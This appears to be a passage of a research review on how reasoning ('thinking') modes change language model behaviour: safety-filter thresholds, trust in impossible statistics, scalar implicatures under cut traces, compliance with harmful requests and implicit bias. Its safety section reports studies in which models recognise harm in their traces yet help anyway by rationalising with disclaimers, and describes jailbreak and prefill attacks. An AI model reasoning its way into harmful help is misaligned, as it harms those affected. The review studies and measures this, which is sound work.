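Across the models studied, thinking generally raised ordinary accuracy, measured at a fixed threshold of 0.5. Recall fell most sharply, from 40.0% to 13.8%, in a version of Llama-3-8B fine-tuned for safety classification. The paper's main text doesn't make clear whether both modes used the same fine-tuned weights. For ordinary chat models such as Qwen2.5, the thinking mode was only a request to reason first.

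Chegini and colleagues attribute the loss to overconfidence. Suppose a filter sees 1,000 harmless messages and may flag 10 of them. If reasoning leaves the model almost certain that 15 are unsafe, the threshold must be high enough to exclude at least five of those, and the filter then misses unsafe messages with even slightly lower scores. In one case, the model's estimate of the chance that a harmless message was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as it reasoned. Without thinking, the models tended to give the harmless messages they misjudged middling scores, which fall below a strict threshold.

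Thinking doesn't always lower recall. On CovidQA, a set of medical questions, it raised QwQ's recall at the 1% limit from 26.6% to 70.6%, because the model already made few false alarms there. Averaging the scores from the two modes raised recall further, to 79.2%. The effect also depends on how confidence is measured. When QwQ stated its confidence as a number on the safety tests, thinking raised recall from 10.0% to 15.5%, though both figures are lower than those from token probabilities.

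### Judging sources

Thinking gives a model a chance to check a claim, but the model may not do so. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, placed models in a workplace chat where four sources disagreed about a number, such as the share of customers a company keeps. In one version, an analyst with data on 2,400 accounts reported 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of 72 to 78%. In another, the interval was 74.97 to 75.03%. That interval is impossible because it is only 0.06 points wide, and a sample of that size should give a width of about 3.5 points.

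They measured the analyst's influence on the model's own estimate:

$$\text{influence} = \frac{\hat{y} - c}{a - c}$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the model's estimate, $a$ is the analyst's figure, and $c$ is the average of the other sources. An influence of 0 means the estimate equals $c$, and 1 means it equals $a$.

Pradhan and Goley compared the two modes in Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and Qwen3-32B, using the same weights for both modes of each model. The required format put the estimate before the explanation, so a model that followed it in non-thinking mode couldn't reason in writing first. When the analyst had no allies in the chat, impossible statistics influenced the models almost as much as valid ones, with a difference of at most 0.03 for every model in both modes. Yet when asked to review the analyst's claim on its own, the same four models identified the impossible interval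 at least 95% of the time.

Thinking changed how much presentation affected the models. Adding a sound method and valid statistics to a bare claim raised the analyst's influence on Qwen3-32B by 0.11 without thinking and by 0.24 with it. The increases without and with thinking were 0.48 and 0.53 for Sonnet, 0.48 and 0.50 for Opus, and 0.35 and 0.33 for Haiku. Qwen's sampling settings also differed slightly between the modes, while the Claude models' settings didn't.

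The models sometimes noted the problem in their traces but carried on. On the customer question, Sonnet questioned the impossible interval in 29% of its traces, more often than the other three models, but still endorsed the analyst in about half of those cases.

The figure of 0.03 is an average over three subjects, so changes in opposite directions may have partly cancelled out. With thinking on, the analyst accounted for 66% of the sources' total influence on Sonnet when the customer statistics were valid and 44% when they were impossible, so Sonnet gave the analyst less weight when the error was easiest to spot. On advertising returns and disease prevalence, where finding the flaw takes specialist knowledge, the impossible statistics slightly raised the analyst's share. The comparison of modes pools the three subjects, so it can't rule out that thinking helped somewhat with the customer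 statistics.

### A task where removing thinking can help

In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can use a pattern that exists only in the prompt. They arranged 16 or 25 unrelated words in a hidden line or grid and gave the model a long sequence in which consecutive words were neighbours in that layout. The model had to supply the next word, and any neighbour of the word before it counted as correct.

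Gemini 2.5 Flash was tested with a budget of 5,000 thinking tokens and with no thinking. Google offers Flash as one model with an adjustable budget, so the weights were presumably the same in both tests. Accuracy often rose sharply when thinking was off, especially for words arranged in a line. With thinking on, Flash was the only one of the four frontier models tested that did poorly on this task. Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot go below 128 thinking tokens, and limiting it to that minimum often made it perform worse.

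Lepori and colleagues speculate that without a trace, Flash has to rely on its internal activations, which may already reflect the hidden layout, and avoids the risk of a faulty written analysis. They found that activations in open-weight models come to mirror the layout, but they couldn't inspect Gemini's. The result for Pro doesn't count against this idea, because a trace limited to 128 tokens may be worse than a full trace or none.

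### What the pattern supports

Thinking seems to help most when the answer depends on intermediate steps that the model can write down. In *Task Complexity Matters* (2026), thinking improved fine-grained emotion labeling in 12 of 14 comparisons but had mixed effects on Amazon reviews, a simpler task. In *IndustryCode* (2026), a benchmark of industrial programming problems, turning thinking on in Doubao-1.6 reduced reasoning failures from 11.8% to 0.8%, but context confusion, or failure to stick to the task's requirements, rose from 1.9% to 29.2%.

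The idea that thinking helps on tasks with many intermediate steps is still too vague to predict results. Counting the edits between two strings takes many such steps, but Qwen3.6-27B gained nothing from thinking on that task. On palindromes, thinking helped or hurt depending on whether the prompt contained samples. Outside IFEval, most of the detailed results also come from only one or two models each, so it's hard to tell whether an effect comes from the task or the model.

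There is much stronger evidence that a single average is a poor guide to which mode to use. The same small change in IFEval score could mislead, in opposite directions, a developer who needs exact formatting and one who needs answers of a set length. For a filter, the choice depends on the false-alarm rate its users will tolerate, and a developer who can afford to run both modes may do best by combining the two scores.

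## Where in the reasoning trace the answer changes

An on/off test compares an answer given before any reasoning with one given after all of it, so it can't detect whether the model would have changed its answer twice along the way. Researchers can examine the points in between by varying how long the model may think, or by cutting a finished trace short and making the model answer from what is left.

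### Varying the budget

In a budget experiment, a researcher runs the same model on the same questions with different numbers of thinking tokens, such as 0, 128, 512 and 1,024, and plots the outcome against the number of tokens.

The dose should again be the number of tokens the model used, not the number it was allowed. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, set three ceilings for four reasoning models and recorded the average number of thinking tokens:

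| Model | Ceiling 1,024 | Ceiling 4,096 | Ceiling 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 437 | 575 | 620 |
| GPT-5.1 | 116 | 118 | 118 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,555 | 1,605 | 1,617 |
| Qwen3 (thinking variant) | 1,321 | 1,440 | 1,436 |

Kraishan tested whether longer thinking weakens biases such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it, and found no reliable decline in any of the four models. That result covers only the thinking lengths the models reached, which did not always match the three token ceilings. For GPT-5.1 the three ceilings were effectively the same setting, because the service converts a ceiling into an effort level. R1 and Qwen3 often overran the lowest ceiling. Claude's average on any one item never went much above 800 tokens, so the experiment did not test how Claude behaves when it thinks for 8,000.

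Asking for a length in the prompt works no better. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B used 433 tokens when asked for 256 and 735 when asked for 1,024.

Enforcing a budget by cutting off the response can cause answer changes that have nothing to do with the reasoning. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) measured the share of problems that a model solved at one budget but missed at a larger one. In one case, excluding cut-off responses reduced this share from 11.7% to 3.3%.

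### Cutting one trace

To cut a trace, the researcher first lets the model finish it, then keeps the first $t$ tokens, adds the closing think tag, and has the model answer immediately. Repeating this for several values of $t$ gives a series of answers from the same trace.

Ding, Yang and Liu (2026) explain in *ThinkJev* that cutting a full reasoning trace after $t$ tokens gives the same answer as running the model with a budget of $t$ tokens, if the random seed and the closing words are the same. This is because the model writes the same first $t$ tokens in both cases. Cutting one trace at different points therefore gives a whole budget curve, though only for that trace.

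The start of the curve needs a separate check. With the whole trace removed, the model should give the same answer as in non-thinking mode, but the two prompts may differ, as they did for some models in *S1Arena-MM*. Ding and colleagues, for example, end each cut trace with a stop sentence that isn't in the non-thinking prompt.

### Two readings of "some"

*Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied both methods to questions with two defensible answers. If a teacher says "some students passed", listeners usually infer that not all did. The sentence would be true even if everyone had passed, but a teacher who knew that would normally have said "all". Linguists call this inference a scalar implicature. The word "or" also leads to one, since "A or B" usually suggests "not both".

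In a typical item, a speaker says "Some boys play", and the model must say whether it would conclude that the speaker believes "Not all boys play". Answering "yes" is the pragmatic reading, which accepts the implicature, and "no" is the literal reading.

Research on people suggests two opposite predictions. On one account, drawing an implicature takes effort, which fits the finding that adults draw fewer implicatures under time pressure. If thinking tokens work like that effort, more thinking should produce more pragmatic answers. On the other account, people draw the implicature by default and cancel it when they check the literal meaning, so more thinking should produce fewer pragmatic answers.

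Let $r_{imk}$ be the share of model $m$'s valid answers to item $i$ in condition $k$ that take the pragmatic reading. The chosen reading is the average over the set of items $I$:

$$R_{mk} = \frac{1}{|I|} \sum_{i \in I} r_{imk}$$

The thinking effect is $\Delta R = R_{\text{natural}} - R_{\text{off}}$, where "natural" means the model runs until it stops on its own or reaches a cap of 8,192 tokens.

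The second measure doesn't depend on which answer the model happens to write. After the trace $y_{ik}$ for question $x_i$, the software supplies the beginning of the answer and compares the probabilities of the two options:

$$L_{ik} = \log \frac{p(\text{pragmatic} \mid x_i, y_{ik})}{p(\text{literal} \mid x_i, y_{ik})}$$

The options are equally likely at $L = 0$, and the literal one is about three times as likely as the other at $L = -1.1$. This measure can detect shifts too small to change the preferred option.

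### From thinking off to full thinking

Kou and colleagues tested 40 open reasoning models and seven closed ones (three from OpenAI, two from Google and two from Anthropic). For the low-thinking side of the comparison, they turned thinking off with the model's native switch where it had one, forced an empty think block in open models without a switch, and used the lowest effort setting for gpt-oss and several closed models.

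Qwen3's answers became much more literal with thinking. These are the changes in the pragmatic reading, in percentage points:

| Test | Qwen3-8B, "some" | Qwen3-8B, "or" | Qwen3-32B, "some" | Qwen3-32B, "or" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core items, yes/no | −28.2 | −36.4 | −51.3 | −46.5 |
| Full held-out set, yes/no | −37.7 | −37.7 | −55.6 | −52.7 |
| Three-way choice | −34.0 | −13.8 | −38.0 | −19.7 |

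The core sets have only 26 to 33 items per word, so their intervals are wide (−41.0 to −16.7 for the first figure). The full sets have 300 items per word and show an effect at least as large.

In 30 of the 40 open models, thinking significantly reduced the pragmatic reading of "some", "or" or both. Four models shifted toward the pragmatic reading, five showed no significant change, and one shifted only in the yes/no format. Kou and colleagues didn't correct this count for the number of tests, but with 80 tests, chance would produce only about two significant shifts toward the literal reading. GPT-5's pragmatic readings also fell between minimal and high effort, by 20.6 points on "some" and 18.8 on "or".

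Because "yes" is always the pragmatic answer in the yes/no format, a model that simply says "no" more often after thinking will look more literal. Kou and colleagues checked for this by rewording the question so that "no" became the pragmatic answer. With this wording, thinking *raised* Qwen3-8B's pragmatic rate by 22.7 points from near zero, so part of its original result probably reflects a drift towards "no".

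The three-way format avoids the problem by having the model choose whether the second sentence must be true, may be true or false, or must be false. In this format, 21 of 24 models became more literal on at least one of the words. But the question is now about what follows from a sentence rather than what a speaker believes, so it is closer to a logic exercise. Kou and colleagues treat it as a check on answer bias rather than a full replication. Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20b are clearer cases than Qwen3-8B because they also became more literal when the question was reversed, Qwen3.5-9B by 31.7 points and gpt-oss-20b by 11.7 points for "some".

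Thinking still improved Qwen3-8B's accuracy on some non-literal language, by 10.7 points on figurative language and by 17.5 points on indirect answers, such as "I've been so bored at work" in reply to a question about wanting a new challenge. In those cases the intended meaning is the only sensible answer, and the model has to work it out from the context.

### One curve, step by step

To find where the reading of "some" changes, Kou and colleagues cut Qwen3-8B's traces on the 300 held-out items at up to eight points. The main points on the curve are these:

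| What the model answers from | Pragmatic reading |
|---|---|
| Non-thinking mode | 38.8% |
| Empty trace | 35.8% |
| First 128 tokens | 52.0% |
| Whole trace | 1.1% |

The empty trace gives almost the same result as non-thinking mode, so cutting the trace seems to have little effect of its own at the start. After 128 tokens, the model accepts "not all" in just over half of its answers, 16.2 percentage points more than with an empty trace (95% interval 12.8 to 19.8). This share falls by 50.9 points over the rest of the trace.

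An on/off test uses only the first and last rows, which show a drop of 37.7 points. That figure is correct, but a model whose pragmatic reading fell from the first token onwards, as Qwen3-32B's did, could produce the same one. Qwen3-32B's pragmatic reading had fallen by 17.2 points after 128 tokens and by 56.7 at the end. Someone who tested Qwen3-8B only with thinking off and with a 128-token budget would reach the opposite conclusion, that thinking makes it more pragmatic.

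The budget experiment, which used newly sampled traces and the smaller core set, produced the same pattern. Compared with thinking off, the pragmatic reading of "some" was 37.2 points higher at 128 tokens, 5.1 points higher at 512, and 21.8 points lower at 1,024. Qwen3's stop sentence mentions limited time, which might encourage a hasty answer, but closing the trace with only the tag produced a similar drop of 24.4 points at 1,024 tokens.

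A rise in the average doesn't show what happened within each trace. In 67.4% of the traces, the model answered pragmatically at one or more early cuts and literally at the end. In 31.4%, it answered literally at every cut. A single pragmatic answer is enough to put a trace in the first group, and that could happen by chance. A model with a constant 10% chance of answering pragmatically would do so at least once in eight independent tries 57% of the time. The rise in the average is better evidence that something changes early in the trace.

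It is less clear what in the text causes the later fall. Kou and colleagues predicted that words such as "technically" would come just before the change. Such words did so in only 20.6% of the traces that changed, and they were just as common in traces that didn't.

Inserting text at the start of the trace gave a clearer result. When Qwen3-32B's trace opened with a sentence about what the speaker intends to convey, the share of pragmatic readings rose from 15.4% to 29.5%. Sentences of the same length about careful reasoning and strict logic lowered it to 10.3% and 9.0%, respectively. The content of the trace therefore affects the answer, though the sentence about intent reversed less than a third of the drop caused by thinking.

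### Exceptions and failed predictions

Kou and colleagues call the pattern "entertain, then cancel", but the name fits some models better than others. Phi-4-reasoning, like Qwen3-32B, shows no early rise. Its rate on "some" only falls, from 61.5% to 9.0%. Skywork-OR1 drops sharply within the first 32 tokens and then stays flat. Qwen3-14B shows both the rise and the fall on "or", rising by 18.8 points after 128 tokens and ending at 0.3%.

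Thinking has the opposite effect in DeepSeek-V4, where it raised the pragmatic reading of "some" by 8.9 points in V4-Pro and 16.9 in V4-Flash. Kou and colleagues tested these models only in the yes/no format, so a drift towards answering "yes" could account for some of the rise.

Thinking raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's pragmatic rate across the logical words by 19.2 points with yes/no questions but lowered it by 9.7 points in the three-way choice. It also made the model answer "yes" more often when the speaker's sentence was missing. Claude Opus 4.8's pragmatic rate rose by 10.8 points with yes/no questions and barely moved in the three-way choice. But it also rose by 5.0 points with the reversed question, which suggests a small real shift towards the pragmatic reading.

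Several predictions that the team had registered before the main runs failed:

- Thinking should have lowered the pooled score on all the scalar items in IMPPRES, the dataset that supplied the "some" and "or" questions. In Qwen3-14B this score barely changed (+0.5 points), although the scores for both words fell.
- The effect should have changed direction as models got larger. No consistent change appeared.
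- The sentence about intent should have restored at least half of the lost pragmatic readings, which it didn't.
- Four planned remedies, two of which involved further training, failed their development tests.

A prediction about which training stage produces the literal reading held in some cases and failed in others. The failures don't change the Qwen3 measurements, but they weaken the case for a general theory. "Default and cancel" describes the way many models handle "some" and "or", but it doesn't yet predict which models or other words will behave the same way.

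The team later used the curve to design a remedy, which it had not preregistered. For questions about what a speaker who says "some" or "or" believes, the remedy takes the model's answer after 128 tokens instead of its final one. On one set of held-out items, this raised Qwen3-8B's share of pragmatic answers from 1.2% to 20.5%. The method has to identify the type of question first, because stopping at 128 tokens would make many mathematics answers wrong.

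### What a forced answer can show

A forced answer shows the answer the model would give if its trace ended at that point. In the original run the trace continued, and the model may not have been close to answering. Kou and colleagues therefore describe the method as an intervention on the trace rather than a readout of a hidden interpretation. In one of their examples, they cut the trace just after it suggests that the answer may be "No", and the model answers "Yes".

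The intervention can also disturb what it measures. *Broken Chains* (Su, Purushothaman and colleagues, 2026) found that DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 53% on mathematics problems with no explicit reasoning, but 17% when a token limit cut its reasoning to half the usual length. They suggest that an unfinished argument misleads the model. The token limit may also have cut off some answers, which would lower the score by itself.

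The implicature data also show signs of disturbance. Kou and colleagues also tested word scales, where, for example, "good" suggests "not excellent". After only 32 tokens of trace, Phi-4-reasoning's written answers on these items jumped towards the pragmatic reading, while the log-odds $L$ hardly moved, from −1.08 to −1.00. The Qwen3.5 models showed a similar jump. For Qwen3.5-9B on "some", 1,163 of 1,800 traces gave an invalid answer at one or more cuts, so its trace-level results describe a minority of traces. Qwen3-8B's curve is more reliable because its pragmatic readings of word scales rose slowly, by only 6.4 points, which suggests that cutting the trace early doesn't push it towards "yes" on everything.

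A model forced to answer partway through its reasoning trace can be right by luck. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) forced an answer after every step of a trace and found the first correct one. On GPQA, Qwen3 scored 37.0% with no trace, 55.8% with the full trace, and 77.9% if it stopped at the first correct answer. That stopping rule requires an answer key. The traces also averaged about 125 steps, so on a multiple-choice test, a model whose guess keeps changing has many chances to be right once.

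Caldarella and colleagues give evidence against the objection that models abandon correct answers because they had only guessed them. On their image-based tests, models abandoned correct answers more often on open questions, where lucky guesses are rarer, than on multiple-choice ones. But stopping once the answer had stayed the same for five steps, a rule that needs no answer key, lowered accuracy from 66.5% with full reasoning to 64.3%.

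Requiring an answer to stay correct at every later cut reduces the role of luck. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes such answers from those that are correct at one cut. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) filters out brief changes by accepting a new answer only after it has held for several sentences. Brief changes were common, at about three per trace on multiple-choice and numerical questions. Averaged over the paper's datasets, Qwen3-4B's forced answer changed in only 32% of queries, and the model wrote another 760 tokens on average after the last change.

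Datta and colleagues conclude that much of a trace explains a decision the model has already made. A stable answer doesn't prove this, since it could start as a weak guess that later reasoning tests and confirms. The written text doesn't reliably show when the model decided, either. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) forced the model to choose a direction at successive points in each trace. It also looked for the point where the text settled on the move the model would make, and found one in only 753 of 1,276 decisions.

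In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared forced answers with probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict the model's final answer from its internal activations, and with a second language model that read the trace so far. On MMLU-Redux, where most questions need recall, probes and forced answers both predicted DeepSeek-R1's final choice well from the beginning, long before the second model could. On the harder GPQA-Diamond, all three methods began near chance and improved at similar rates. That agreement is good evidence that early forced answers aren't just a result of cutting the trace short.

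The methods disagreed on smaller models distilled from R1. As those traces went on, the probes became more accurate, while forced answers stayed about as accurate as before. Boppana and colleagues suggest that this may be because the forcing prompt is unlike anything the model would write itself. Forced answers can therefore fail to show a change that is already present in the activations.

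## How responses to harmful requests and social bias change

Post-training teaches a model to do what users ask, but also to refuse some requests. These aims conflict when a request is harmful, and thinking mode could plausibly strengthen either one. A trace could help the model apply its safety training by letting it recognise the danger before it starts to answer. OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety rules, relies on this idea. But a trace could also make the model more likely to comply, because much of the training that teaches a model to reason rewards it for reaching a solution.

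### Four Qwen3 models with the same weights

In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) ran four Qwen3 models in both modes on 1,636 harmful requests from two public benchmarks, AILuminate and SORRY-Bench. Each Qwen3 model uses the same weights in both modes, unlike the Olmo 3 Instruct and Think models they also compared. Each model responded once to each request in each mode, and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether each response gave substantive help with the request.

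| Model | Unsafe answers, thinking off | Unsafe answers, thinking on | Paired change in points (95% interval) | McNemar's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 47.1% | 52.8% | +6.2 (3.9 to 8.4) | p < 0.001 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 31.7% | 40.8% | +9.2 (7.1 to 11.4) | p < 0.001 |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.4% | 18.9% | +3.2 (1.5 to 4.9) | p < 0.001 |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.3% | 20.0% | +1.7 (0.1 to 3.4) | p = 0.0535 |

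The paired change uses only requests that got a final answer in both modes, so it can differ slightly from the gap between the two percentages. Thinking mode clearly made the three smaller models less safe. The result for Qwen3-8B is borderline, since the interval barely excludes zero and the p-value from McNemar's test is just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The two larger models ran at the same reduced numerical precision in both modes, and the effect could differ at full precision.

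### Answers, traces and missing answers

A trace can contain usable instructions even when the final answer refuses. Scoring only the answer would count that response as safe, although anyone running an open model can read the trace. Latif and colleagues therefore judged the two parts separately and also combined them. If $h(z)$ is 1 when text $z$ gives substantive harmful help and 0 otherwise, the combined score is

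$$h_{\text{either}} = \max\{h(\text{trace}),\ h(\text{answer})\}$$

When the trace and answer are scored together, thinking raised the unsafe rate by 10.0, 13.4, 6.5 and 5.2 points, from the smallest model to the largest, and all four increases are highly significant. For Qwen3-8B, the increase is three times as large as for answers alone. But non-thinking mode writes no trace, so only thinking mode can be marked unsafe because of one. The combined score measures how much harmful text a user could see, while the answer score is the fairer test of whether thinking changed which requests the model would answer.

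The choice matters even more for some larger models. Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, used Qwen3Guard, a model trained to classify unsafe text, and took the majority of nine votes on each text. These are the unsafe rates on their version of SORRY-Bench, which includes many reworded requests:

| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on, trace | Thinking on, answer | Thinking on, either part |
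|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8.79% | 9.45% | 11.48% | 15.63% |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.03% | 16.76% | 13.30% | 21.88% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.47% | 9.94% | 9.25% | 15.43% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 14.92% | 7.58% | 9.12% | 12.31% |

Li and colleagues report that Qwen3-32B was 3.1 times as likely to give an unsafe response with thinking as without it, counting both the thinking traces and the answers. Counting only the answers, it was 1.9 times as likely. GLM-4.5-Air was safer with thinking by both measures.

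Judging the whole response at once doesn't solve the problem. In another experiment by Latif and colleagues, on the reasoning model VibeThinker-3B, the judge labelled 41 of 1,600 responses safe as a whole even though it labelled their final answers unsafe.

Missing answers should be counted separately from refusals because a model that runs out of tokens hasn't refused. VibeThinker-3B gave a final answer to only 765 of the 1,200 AILuminate requests, and 140 of those answers (18.3%) were unsafe. Counting the missing answers as refusals would lower the unsafe rate to 11.7%, making the model look safer because it failed to finish. The Qwen3 results hardly depend on this choice, since every model finished at least 98% of its answers with thinking on. Even if all ten of Qwen3-8B's missing answers had been unsafe, its unsafe rate would have risen only from 20.0% to 20.5%.

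### The same direction on other benchmarks

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Backfires*, found larger effects on three other sets of harmful requests. GPT-4.1 rated each response from 1 to 5, and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. Each cell gives the harmful rate with thinking off and then on:

| Model | HEx-PHI (300 requests) | HarmBench (200 requests) | AgentHarm (52 requests) |
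|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 15.39% → 22.94% | 13.50% → 22.61% | 25.00% → 30.77% |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.76% → 15.72% | 14.50% → 19.00% | 23.08% → 26.92% |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.63% → 23.12% | 4.52% → 30.21% | 13.46% → 28.85% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.41% → 14.10% | 10.50% → 15.30% | 17.31% → 21.15% |

All 12 rates went up. Some increases are tiny in absolute terms (Qwen3-8B's on AgentHarm is two requests), but Qwen3-32B's are too large to dismiss. A command in the prompt turned thinking off, so the wording also differed slightly between the modes.

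### What might cause the increase

The traces give some evidence that reasoning favours completing the task. In *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied how several reasoning models responded to 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, a benchmark of attempts to get around safety training. In nearly 80% of the unsafe cases they analysed, the model identified the harm in its trace but helped anyway, which they call self-jailbreak. Among Qwen3-8B's cases, 58% of the traces included reasoning that a warning or disclaimer was enough to make an answer acceptable, and 37% included a reinterpretation of the request as innocent, for example as a student's question.

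This doesn't show that the reasoning caused the harmful answers. On the other benchmarks, Qwen3-8B also gave some harmful answers with thinking off, so some of these requests might have succeeded without a reasoning trace. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested this more directly in four reasoning models. They found points where a trace shifted between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance, then sampled 100 final responses from just before each shift and 100 from just after. Between 71% and 92% of the shifts, depending on the model, made no significant difference to how often the model refused.

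Yan and colleagues propose an explanation based on the internal activations of Qwen3-4B. These activations distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones in both modes, so thinking didn't stop the model from detecting harm. In non-thinking mode, they also clearly separated requests the model would refuse from those it would fulfil, especially inside the empty think block, but in thinking mode the two groups overlapped within the traces. The researchers then found attention heads (the parts of a layer that select which earlier tokens to read) that focused on the empty block as the model began its answer. Disabling these heads weakened the internal signal of refusal more than disabling random ones did. The researchers suggest that the empty block makes refusal easier by holding back rationalisation.

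The experiment that disabled the attention heads is decent evidence that they support refusal in non-thinking mode, but weaker evidence about why thinking raises the rate of harmful responses. In thinking mode, the prompt has no empty block for the heads to attend to, so some change in attention is inevitable. The experiment also measured a signal in the activations rather than how often the model refused.

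### Models and requests for which thinking helps

*SafeRBench* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that whether thinking made answers safer or riskier depended on model size. The benchmark has 1,128 harmful queries, balanced across six subjects and three levels of severity. GPT-4o rated each answer from 0 to 3 for risk and from 0 to 3 for how easily someone could carry it out. Thinking made Qwen3-0.6B riskier. It made the mid-sized Qwen3 models safer, with lower risk, less usable answers and more refusals, but made the largest model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, riskier. Gao and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps once a model is capable enough to use it well, and that the largest model has too strong a tendency to help.

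Whether thinking makes a model's responses safer or less safe can also depend on the kind of request. Across ten hybrid models, Li and colleagues found that thinking tended to make responses less safe when nobody had tampered with the model's output. On requests disguised by known attack techniques, the Qwen3 models were still less safe with thinking, while GPT-OSS, Seed-OSS and GLM-4.5-Air were safer.

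Thinking helped most consistently against attacks that supply the opening words of the model's response. Under the strongest version, GPT-OSS-120B gave unsafe responses to 35.2% of the requests in one benchmark without thinking and to none with it. The model can use its reasoning trace to reject a harmful opening, whereas it tends to continue that opening when answering directly. However, the attack differs slightly between modes because the inserted words begin the trace in thinking mode and the answer in non-thinking mode.

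Ri and colleagues add a measurement that the other studies lack, namely how often the models refuse harmless requests. They used 2,500 harmful prompts and 2,885 benign ones, sampled 32 responses to each prompt in each mode, and recorded whether the majority were refusals. Thinking changed the majority for at most 30% of the prompts. It moved Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning towards compliance, so they wrongly refused fewer benign requests but helped with more harmful ones. GPT-OSS-20B moved the other way. No model improved on both kinds of prompt. (Only Qwen3-8B has a native off switch, so the other three results come from forcing the model to skip its trace.)

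Thinking can shift the threshold of a safety filter. If it also mainly shifts how readily a model complies with requests, a benchmark made up only of harmful requests misses the change in how the model responds to harmless ones. In that case, Qwen3-8B looks less safe with thinking and GPT-OSS-20B looks safer, although neither has become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

### Why the studies disagree

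The choice of judge has a large effect on the size of the result. Besides Claude Haiku 4.5, Latif and colleagues used Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, on the AILuminate requests, and SORRY-Bench's own judge on the SORRY-Bench requests. The table gives the change in points when thinking is on:

| Model | Claude Haiku 4.5, both benchmarks | Llama Guard 2, AILuminate | SORRY-Bench's judge, SORRY-Bench |
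|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | +5.7 | +13.2 | +14.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | +9.1 | +12.5 | +22.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | +2.5 | +5.8 | +21.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | +1.7 | +5.5 | +21.5 |

The same effect is barely detectable with one judge and exceeds 20 points with another. Part of the difference may come from the traces. When Latif and colleagues reworded the requests, SORRY-Bench's judge was given the raw response, including any trace, for over half of the rewordings. If the same happened with the original requests, its figures include harmful traces as well as harmful answers. Still, there was an increase with every judge at every model size, so changing the judge alone probably wouldn't reverse the direction.

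A graded scale could reverse the measured effect of thinking on safety. Suppose thinking changes 20 answers rated 1 for risk into 15 rated 0 and five rated 3. The total risk falls from 20 to 15, so *SafeRBench* would record an improvement in average risk. But the number of seriously harmful answers rises from zero to five, so a benchmark that counts only serious harm would record a decline in safety. The choice of scale can't be the whole explanation, because the mid-sized models in *SafeRBench* also refused more often with thinking. The refusal count is itself imperfect because it relies on stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". With thinking on, 70% of Qwen3-8B's answers contained no such phrase, yet their average risk was only about 10 on a scale of 0 to 100, so many of them must have avoided giving harmful help in some other way.

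The choice of requests matters at least as much. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B complied with 86.9% of the harmful prompts in Ri and colleagues' deliberately difficult test, but gave harmful responses to only 15.7% of those in HEx-PHI. Ri and colleagues also found that a simple classifier could usually predict refusal from the model's activations at the first token of the trace, and that responses sharing the first fifth of a trace nearly always ended the same way. Thinking may therefore change the outcome mainly for borderline requests. Benchmarks differ in how many of these they contain, which could change the measured effect of thinking.

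Model size doesn't explain why the studies disagree. Yan and colleagues found increases in four models that are all between the two extremes of *SafeRBench* in size. The studies also rank these four models differently in thinking mode. Qwen3-32B had the second-lowest risk of the four in *SafeRBench* but the highest harmful rate on both HEx-PHI and HarmBench.

Training may matter more than size. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B-A22B are the two flagships, and their post-training differed from that of the smaller models. Qwen3-32B had the largest increase in both studies that compared it with smaller models using a simple harmful-or-not score, and Qwen3-235B-A22B is the large model that became riskier in *SafeRBench*. The training explanation is a guess from two models, and *SafeRBench* doesn't single out Qwen3-32B as an exception among the mid-sized models.

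Sampling settings probably don't explain the difference either. Gao and colleagues used the developers' recommended settings, but so did Li and colleagues, who found Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B less safe with thinking. The improvement in *SafeRBench*'s mid-sized models remains unexplained. Scoring one saved set of responses with each study's judge would at least separate the effect of the judge from that of the requests. The reason thinking affects GPT-OSS and GLM-4.5-Air differently from Qwen3 is also unclear. OpenAI's safety training may have taught GPT-OSS to use its traces to check requests, but comparing the two modes can't test that.

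### Social bias

A model can avoid openly biased statements and still link social groups with stereotypes when a task measures those links indirectly. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, used a task modelled on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists measure how quickly people pair groups with ideas. The model gets a shuffled list of words about careers and families, for example, and must label each word with either "Ben" or "Julia". If $p_c$ is the share of career words it labels "Ben" and $p_f$ is the share of family words it labels "Julia", the bias score is

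$$b = p_c + p_f - 1$$

A score of 1 means that every choice followed the stereotype, 0 means no overall lean, and −1 means that every choice went against it. Apsel and Jones ran 15 such tests on race, gender, religion and health, 50 times each per condition. Their four pairs of conditions are not the same kind of comparison:

| Models | What differs between the conditions | Standard | With reasoning | Change |
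|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Thinking switch | 0.589 | 0.181 | −0.408 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Thinking switch | 0.519 | 0.491 | −0.028 |
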